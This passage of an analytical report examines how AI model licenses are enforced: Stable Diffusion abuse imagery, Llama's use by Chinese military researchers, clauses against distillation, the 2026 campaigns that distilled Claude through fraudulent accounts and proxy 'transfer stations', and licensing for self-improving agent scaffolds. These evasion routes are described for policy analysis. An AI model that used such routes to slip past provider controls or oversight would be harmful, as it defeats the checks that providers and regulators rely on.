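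Many of those cases may not be violations. An application's MIT label covers its own code, and OpenRAIL-M lets people license their own additions as they like. The program often contains no copy of the model and downloads it from Hugging Face when someone runs it, so the user gets the model from a page that shows its license. The team's preliminary look at commercial services supports this reading. Of the repositories that call a proprietary model over the internet, 81.5 percent also have permissive licenses, yet the provider's terms still apply to their users.

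The missing label still matters because OpenRAIL-M obliges anyone who builds an application on the model to require the application's users to comply with its use restrictions. A person who sees only an MIT license has no reason to suspect that some uses are prohibited, unless the developer warns them elsewhere, such as on the application's website, which the audit did not cover.

A follow-up study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), used a different sample and found that machine-learning licenses were kept in 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application. One example is StarCoder, a code-writing model that Hugging Face asks people to accept a license and share their contact details to download. Of the 321 applications built on StarCoder that had an identifiable license, 314 had dropped StarCoder's, although many of their developers had presumably clicked to accept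 it.

Carelessness probably explains more of this than defiance, since people neglect even duties as easy as keeping a notice. Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which over 96 percent of permissively labeled models and datasets lacked the full license text that their licenses require.

Neither audit measures how people use the models. A user may omit the OpenRAIL text from a photo editor and never make a harmful picture, or leave the license file untouched and use the model to harass someone. The audits also cover only public code, so they miss people who generate images at home without publishing a repository.

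### A forbidden use on a large scale

Stable Diffusion's license forbids exploiting or harming minors "in any way", and people have broken this rule many times. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery online, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. It did not trace every image to a particular model, but Stable Diffusion was the best-known image generator that people could run this way.

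No licensor of Stable Diffusion seems to have sued anyone over such images, and McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that responsible-use clauses had not been tested in court. Prosecutors and companies that host content have acted instead. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Investigators learned of him because Instagram had reported his account. The charges rested on obscenity law and did not depend on the license.

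Websites that host models also made their own rules. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, report that Hugging Face bans all sexual content involving minors. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had almost no moderation at first but adopted similar bans in mid-2023. Its moderators check new images from any model its uploader has marked as representing a minor. Gorwa and Veale doubt that people who want to make abuse imagery would mark their models. When Civitai began removing other material, such as models of celebrities, one user described spending an hour downloading favorites before they disappeared.

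Withdrawing a model does not work well either. In August 2024 Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face. Other people uploaded copies, as the license's "irrevocable" grant allowed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) ranks by downloads the models added to the site between August 2024 and August 2025. Two copies of version 1.5 made the top ten, one of them in second place.

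People who risk years in prison over abuse imagery will hardly worry about a breach of contract, so the license could add very little to the criminal law. Most people who might run a self-improvement experiment obey the law and are considering something legal, so the license's failure to stop abuse imagery is weaker evidence of how a license would affect them.

### When a host enforces a license

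Hugging Face has acted on a use restriction at least once. In August 2023 it received a request to remove a model that imitated the voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, apparently so that people could make him sing. The model's creator had built it with software whose license prohibits "religious and political activities", and Hugging Face staff cited this clause when they took the model down. After journalists reported on the case, the company said the rights holder had made the request. Gorwa and Veale note that it remains unclear whether officials had applied any pressure.

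So a use restriction can have an effect without a lawsuit, even if its author doesn't know who broke it. But the clause suppressed what looks like political satire, and similar vague terms could do so again. The removal was also unusually easy to justify because the model was on the host's own site, under a name that made its purpose obvious. Many OpenRAIL terms require harder judgments, such as whether someone used a model "with the purpose of harming others". Under European law, a host generally has to remove material only when it can tell, without a detailed investigation, that the material is illegal.

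Hugging Face's handling of GPT-4chan suggests that the company knew the limits of use restrictions. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum, then let it post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face is among the strongest supporters of OpenRAIL, but its staff could not find a license or an access rule that would confine the model to research, so they blocked downloads. Gorwa and Veale argue that if licensors leave enforcement to the host, use restrictions become a more expensive and less consistent kind of content moderation.

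### Whether the licenses deter anyone

The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* argues that the restrictions deter people even without active enforcement, because "there is always an enforcement potential". It leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion and concedes that the restrictions may not be enough by themselves. Mitchell expects a legal threat to deter mainly people who can be held to account, and points out that suing someone with no money may produce only an order to stop.

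A company with a legal department fits Mitchell's description well. IBM asked for waivers from the JSON license, and Apache removed code covered by it, because of one sentence forbidding evil uses. This is evidence that cautious organizations react to use restrictions, but it doesn't show that they gave up anything harmful, since IBM presumably had no harmful use in mind. Demonstrating deterrence would require finding a company that wanted to do something forbidden and dropped the idea because of the license. Such decisions happen in private, so the lack of published examples doesn't prove that there are none.

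There is a little more evidence that the licenses spread norms, at least among the people who write them. McDuff and colleagues found that the licenses for BLOOM, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma restrict harassment in similar ways, and that some share almost identical wording. A French government center that advises on digital regulation says it prefers very open models whose licenses do not allow unethical use. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, restricted the use of its V3 model, then released its next model, R1, under the MIT license. R1 came first in the download ranking and the copy of Stable Diffusion came second, so users evidently welcomed strong models with or without restrictions.

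According to McDuff and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's license went from use restrictions to open source and back again. These changes may allow a better test of whether use restrictions deter harmful uses. A researcher could count how many of the fine-tuned models published under each license served a purpose that the restricted version forbids. Interviews with corporate lawyers about projects they had turned down would also help. Nobody seems to have published either study, so the claim that these licenses deter harmful uses rests mostly on plausibility.

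### What carries over to self-improvement code

An agent scaffold would share some of Stable Diffusion's problems. People could download it without giving a real name, run it where the licensor can't see, and keep their copies if the developer withdrew it. Many would probably drop the license label from whatever they built. Other conditions differ:

| | Stable Diffusion | Self-improvement code |
|---|---|---|
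| Who can use it | Almost anyone with a suitable computer | Mostly programmers and researchers |
| Cost | Very little per image | From one overnight run on a single processor to about $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment |
| Public output | Images that people often share | Often none |
| Other companies involved | None if the user works offline | Often a model provider or a cloud company |
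| Law against the dangerous use | Criminal law in many countries | Only proposals in the US Congress |

Having fewer capable users helps the licensor. Many of them work for universities and companies, care about their reputations and read one another's papers, so a clear clause about isolation might become a shared standard among them. It could also serve as a reminder to people who are careless but not malicious. Offenders on a dark-web forum had no such standards for a licensor to appeal to. This advantage may not last, because coding agents let people with less skill set up an experiment, and programs like autoresearch already cost little to run.

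When experiments are expensive, a cloud company or model provider could also step in, as Hugging Face did with the Xi Jinping model. But it would first have to notice that a customer's ordinary-looking computing job was an agent rewriting itself.

The most serious difference is that the owner of a self-rewriting agent may publish nothing. Offenders who made abuse imagery shared it, which allowed the Internet Watch Foundation to count the images and Instagram to report a suspect. Even if the improved agent appears online, a host can't tell from the files whether the machine had an open internet connection during the run.

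## Llama and model distillation: breaches by identified users

People who break a license sometimes publish accounts of it under their own names. In 2024 Meta learned that Chinese military researchers had built on its Llama language model despite a ban on military use. In 2026 American companies and security agencies named Chinese AI companies that they accused of training models in breach of American companies' terms of service. Nobody seems to have sued in either case.

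### A military tool built on Llama

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about a program called ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers made ChatBIT by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and support operational decisions, and planned to extend it to strategic planning and command.

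ChatBIT may not have been very capable. The paper did not explain how performance was measured, and a Meta vice president called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most language models. The breach was fairly clear, because Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The clause appears under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm. Because ChatBIT was meant to gather intelligence for an army, it would be a weak defense to say that answering an analyst's questions hurts nobody.

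Meta's director of public policy told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang mention no legal action, and nobody seems to have reported any since. They write that Meta has few ways to enforce its terms because the models are public. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see the prompts or outputs of a downloaded model unless users share them with Meta or publish them.

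The researchers' openness suggests that they expected no consequences under the license, and they had good reason. American law generally protects foreign states and their agencies from lawsuits. The exception for commercial activity would probably not cover an army's research institute. Meta could have sued in China instead, but it would have had to ask a Chinese judge to restrain the country's own armed forces.

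### The exception for allied governments

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta made Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. Startup Daily says the permission reportedly extends to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* lists Lockheed Martin and Oracle among the first partners. Oracle used Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose problems faster.

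Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still includes the ban, and the company considers requests for prohibited uses case by case. A copyright owner is free to do this, but whether a use is allowed then depends as much on who the user is as on what the user does.

Exceptions of this kind could weaken a safety clause in court. Suppose a developer forbids unattended self-rewriting on an open network but lets one company do it. If the developer later seeks an injunction against someone else, it must prove that it is likely to suffer serious harm, as Jacobsen had to. The defendant would point out that the developer had tolerated the same risk from a partner. Draft C bases permission on how people set up the test machine, so it avoids this problem as long as the developer grants no exceptions.

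### Clauses against building other models

Some licenses already forbid using one model to build another. These are the closest existing terms to a ban on building successors. They are aimed mainly at distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) forbids using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Read literally, this ban covers a safety researcher who uses Llama 2 to label the parts of a smaller model, if the labels help somebody improve that model. Llama 3 came with the same ban in April 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta removed it from the Llama 3.1 license in July. Developers may now train on Llama's output, but if they distribute the resulting model, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community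 License* and *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* both contain this rule.

Stability AI's (2024) Community License forbids using the company's models or their output "to create or improve any foundational generative AI model". It exempts Stability's own models and any "Derivative Works", which it defines to include models derived from a model's output. A rival model trained on that output would therefore seem to be exempt. Because this would make the ban ineffective, a court would probably look for a narrower reading. Stability's 2026 license page, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Competing Foundational Models*, instead restricts "competing" foundational models and forbids using a model or its output to create a "new" architecture.

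DeepSeek (2023) used an OpenRAIL-style license that let people train other models on its model's output. The license counted a distilled model as a derivative, so its use restrictions, including a ban on military use "in any way", still applied to the distilled model. When the company switched to the MIT license for R1, it dropped the military ban and every other restriction on use. DeepSeek (2025) announced the release with the slogan "Distill & commercialize freely!" The terms for DeepSeek's online service also allow customers to train other models on its answers.

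| License | May people use the model to build others? |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Not other large language models |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Yes, if the name of any distributed model begins with "Llama" |
| Stability AI Community License | Not foundational models, with an unclear exception |
| DeepSeek License 1.0 | Yes, but the forbidden uses carry over |
| MIT, for DeepSeek-R1 | Yes |

The bans in the Llama and Stability licenses seem to have a commercial purpose. The Llama 2 license allowed a lab to run a Llama 2 agent overnight on an open network, repeatedly writing its own training data and fine-tuning itself on them, because the result was a derivative of Llama 2. It barred the same lab from using Llama 2's output to improve a language model from another family, even a small, harmless one for translation. Stability AI's *License Update* explains the company's terms mostly by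 reference to revenue, with free use for businesses that earn up to $1 million a year.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives both safety and competitive reasons. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* warns that a model trained on Claude's answers will lack Claude's safeguards and that Anthropic cannot monitor how people use it. It also objects to customers using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. The examples mostly reflect the concern about competition, since customers may train tools for summarizing text or detecting anomalies, but not general-purpose chatbots. A clause written only for safety would restrict models based on what they could do and how carefully they had been tested, whether or not they competed with Claude.

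Like Neo4j, these companies have sales to protect. If they do not sue to enforce their terms, a volunteer who licenses code with a safety clause is even less likely to sue.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had run another 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Ingham's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI* (2026).

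Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), took up the complaint in a joint advisory on September 8. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI violated American terms of use by sending requests through resellers and through "transfer stations", proxies that get around regional restrictions and make customers hard to trace. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

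Parts of the advisory would not hold up well in a lawsuit. It states that DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of those listed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025 and could have helped only with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under Apache 2.0, so Moonshot could distill it without breaching any terms of service. These errors do not refute the main accusation, but a plaintiff would have to connect particular accounts to a particular company and show which terms it broke.

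Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu, according to an American official quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. In public, China has accused Washington of "hegemonism" and argued that American firms do similar things, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Moonshot denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

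The Chinese officials are right that distillation is legal and common, and American labs use it on their own models. But this does not answer the complaint about fake accounts, because a company can break a contract by doing something otherwise lawful.

Sources also disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. Such documents show that the practice is widespread,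 but they don't establish how much of the progress is due to it. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without American output, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

### What the labs did instead of suing

The labs mainly relied on technical measures. Anthropic described behavioral fingerprints, stricter checks on new accounts, information-sharing with other labs, and classifiers that flag suspicious requests. The agencies recommended similar steps and also advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data would be less useful.

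These measures have not ended the practice. The advisory describes companies that switch automatically to another route when a lab tries to block them. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba operation. That is far more than the figure from June, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

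Anthropic also appealed to the U.S. government, which has tools that no licensor has. In November, for example, the government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

No American lab seems to have sued a Chinese company for breaching its terms. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a Chinese expert who accused Anthropic of "using litigation to build barriers", but it does not identify a lawsuit. The labs have not publicly explained their restraint. One likely reason is that copyright would help them little, since Anthropic's terms give customers the rights in Claude's answers. The labs would mainly have a contract claim against whoever opened the account, often under a false name or through a reseller. A lawsuit could also force a lab to reveal how it detects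 distillation.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 without being sued, and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). Its founder made the decision years before the US threatened sanctions. He may have been thinking of American terms of service, or he may have wanted ByteDance to develop its own methods, so the case is only weak evidence that license terms deter large companies.

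### Hosted access and published code

When a company runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through them, so the company can keep logs and limit or close accounts. Databricks' *Kimi Model Terms* allow Databricks to suspend a customer immediately if it "reasonably suspects" a violation. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has also published weights for download, and nobody can stop a person who runs a downloaded copy at home.

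A publisher can still formally end a license. Stability's Community License requires users to delete the model when their license ends, but Stability cannot see whether they do. Meta could have sent the ChatBIT researchers a similar demand, but that would not have removed the files from their computers.

Hosting a model also gives the provider only limited control. Military researchers in China have trained systems on the output of hosted American models as well as on Llama. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for monitoring social media, although AsiaOne reports that Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China. If a provider closes an account, the customer still keeps the answers it has already received.

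A self-improvement run is easier to interrupt, because the agent needs the model's next answer to make its next change. If the provider cuts off the account, the run stops until somebody connects the scaffold to another model. A lab with an open-weight model on its own machines could do that in minutes, perhaps with worse results.

A developer who wants to be able to cut off users could therefore offer the agent as an online service and keep the code private. But the developer would have to pay for servers and check who the customers were, and other researchers could no longer inspect or repair the program. As a compromise, the developer could publish the scaffold but keep one important part on a server. This would work only while that part was hard to replace, which for most scaffolds would probably not be long.

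### When a named foreign lab breaks the terms

Suppose the developer of an agent licensed under draft C reads a paper from a laboratory abroad about an agent that rewrote itself for a month with open internet access. The paper lists the developer's scaffold among the tools used, so the developer has the user's name and a written admission, which is much more than most licensors get.

The developer could still struggle to get a court order that the laboratory would obey. American copyright law generally does not cover copying abroad, so the developer would probably have to sue under the law of the laboratory's country. Nearly every country protects foreign authors' code, but the developer would need local lawyers, and the case would take several years. An American judgment would have some force against a company with offices or customers in the United States, and almost none against a state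 institute that has neither.

A license can improve these odds a little by sending disputes to arbitration. More than 170 countries, including China, have joined a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, whereas Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. However, this would help only if the laboratory had accepted the license as a contract, and an award against an army's research institute would probably be no easier to enforce than a judgment.

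Letters to other organizations are cheaper and might work sooner. If the paper names the language model, the developer can report the experiment to the model's provider, which can check its logs and close the account. A cloud company could do the same with rented machines. A conference might question the laboratory about its safeguards, which would matter to researchers who want to publish there. The developer could also write to a government, though an unknown programmer is unlikely to get the attention that Anthropic did. American export rules would give officials little help with the scaffold itself, because they generally exempt software already freely available to the public.

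A laboratory that uses its own processors and an open-weight model, and does not care about foreign conferences, could ignore all of these letters. The developer could publish a warning and withhold future versions from the official repository, but the laboratory would keep the version it had and any improved agents it had already produced.
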